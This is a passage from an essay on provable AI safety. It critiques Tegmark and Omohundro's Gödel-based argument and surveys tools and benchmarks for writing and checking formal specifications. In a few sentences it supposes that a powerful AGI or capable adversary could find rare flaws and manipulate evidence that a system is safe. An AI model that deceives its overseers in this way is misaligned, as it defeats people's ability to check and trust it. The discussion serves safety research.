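Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument that safety requires proof on Gödel's completeness theorem. If a system is described by axioms in a standard formal logic, the theorem guarantees that every statement true in all situations that fit the axioms has a proof. So if a safety property has no proof, at least one situation fits the axioms and violates the property. Since computers have finitely many states, they conclude that there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AGI may well find.

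An electronic lock shows where the argument is weak. Take these axioms:

1. The door opens only if the motor runs.
2. The motor runs only if the controller sends a signal.

Nobody can prove from these two axioms that the door opens only after someone enters the right code. The theorem guarantees that some situation fits both axioms but breaks the property, such as one where the controller sends its signal without a code. The real controller may never do that. The property can't be proved because the description is incomplete, and a third axiom about the controller would make it provable. Even then, a burglar with a crowbar could open the door, because the first axiom is false of real doors. The theorem connects proofs only to the description of the lock, so someone still has to show that the description fits the lock.

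The argument works for a computer if people have correctly described all its states and rules, and it doesn't need Gödel's theorem. A search through every state the computer can reach either finds a violation or proves there is none. But a device with one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A short proof may exist, as it did for the adder, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one or provide a way to find it among exponentially many candidates.

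The same large numbers can also protect a system that lacks a proof. An attacker could guess a 128-bit encryption key, so it is not strictly true that nobody without the key can read a message. But a single guess has about a 1 in 3 × 10^38 chance of succeeding, and people sensibly rely on those odds. Cryptographers prove the weaker claim that an attacker with limited computing power has almost no chance, provided that certain calculations are as hard as they seem. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend this branch of cryptography as a model for provable security, although their Gödel argument seems to rule out conditional guarantees like these.

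Their more practical point still holds. A capable adversary can manipulate evidence that a system is safe, and may be much better than human testers at finding a rare flaw. This is a strong reason to prefer a proof where one is available, but it doesn't mean that every system without a proof will fail.

### Properties that people can write down

Tegmark and Omohundro's main answer to the specification problem is to start with properties that are easy to specify, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A proof of this wouldn't stop a thief who has tricked an employee into revealing a password, because that thief has valid credentials, but it would stop anyone trying to get in through a bug, however clever they are. Ammann cites evidence that this works against real attackers, from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In that programme,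 verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

Specifying a whole system is sometimes easier than specifying its parts. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, but "the car keeps at least a metre away from people" is fairly easy to write down. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. This works well for compression or sorting, but nobody has an obviously correct program for conversation, even a slow one.

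AI can also help people write specifications. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes having it suggest them, criticise them and find cases in which two candidates differ. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that does something similar with examples. For a program that finds the elements two lists share, it asked the user whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. The user answered no, which ruled out every version that kept repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share who judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40% to 84% with the tool. In another study, conditions that language models wrote for existing Java programs caught one in eight real bugs.

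A computer can also help check a specification. It takes a correct example, such as 3, 1, 2 becoming 1, 2, 3, and tests whether the specification accepts it. It then alters the output and tests whether the specification rejects it. If the altered output is an empty list, a specification that requires only ordered output will accept it, which exposes the flaw. The method needs examples with known answers, and the altered outputs have to resemble the wrong outputs that a program or an attacker would produce.

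Language models still write weak specifications. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) examined conditions that accepted the correct program but failed to reject a deliberately broken one. Most constrained the returned value too loosely, and more than a third of the missed cases involved programs that return a single simple value. In *VERINA* (2025), a model ignored every stated restriction on a program's input and wrote only "True". Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

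People will still have to approve what the models write, and they may not be good at it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that programmers given a written description of a function judged machine-written conditions for it poorly and with too much confidence. TiCoder's users did much better, perhaps because they judged concrete examples instead of formulas. This is encouraging for sorting and finding shared elements, where a few examples are enough to show what someone meant. Examples help much less with weapons, where the most important replies may be ones that no one thought to use as an example.
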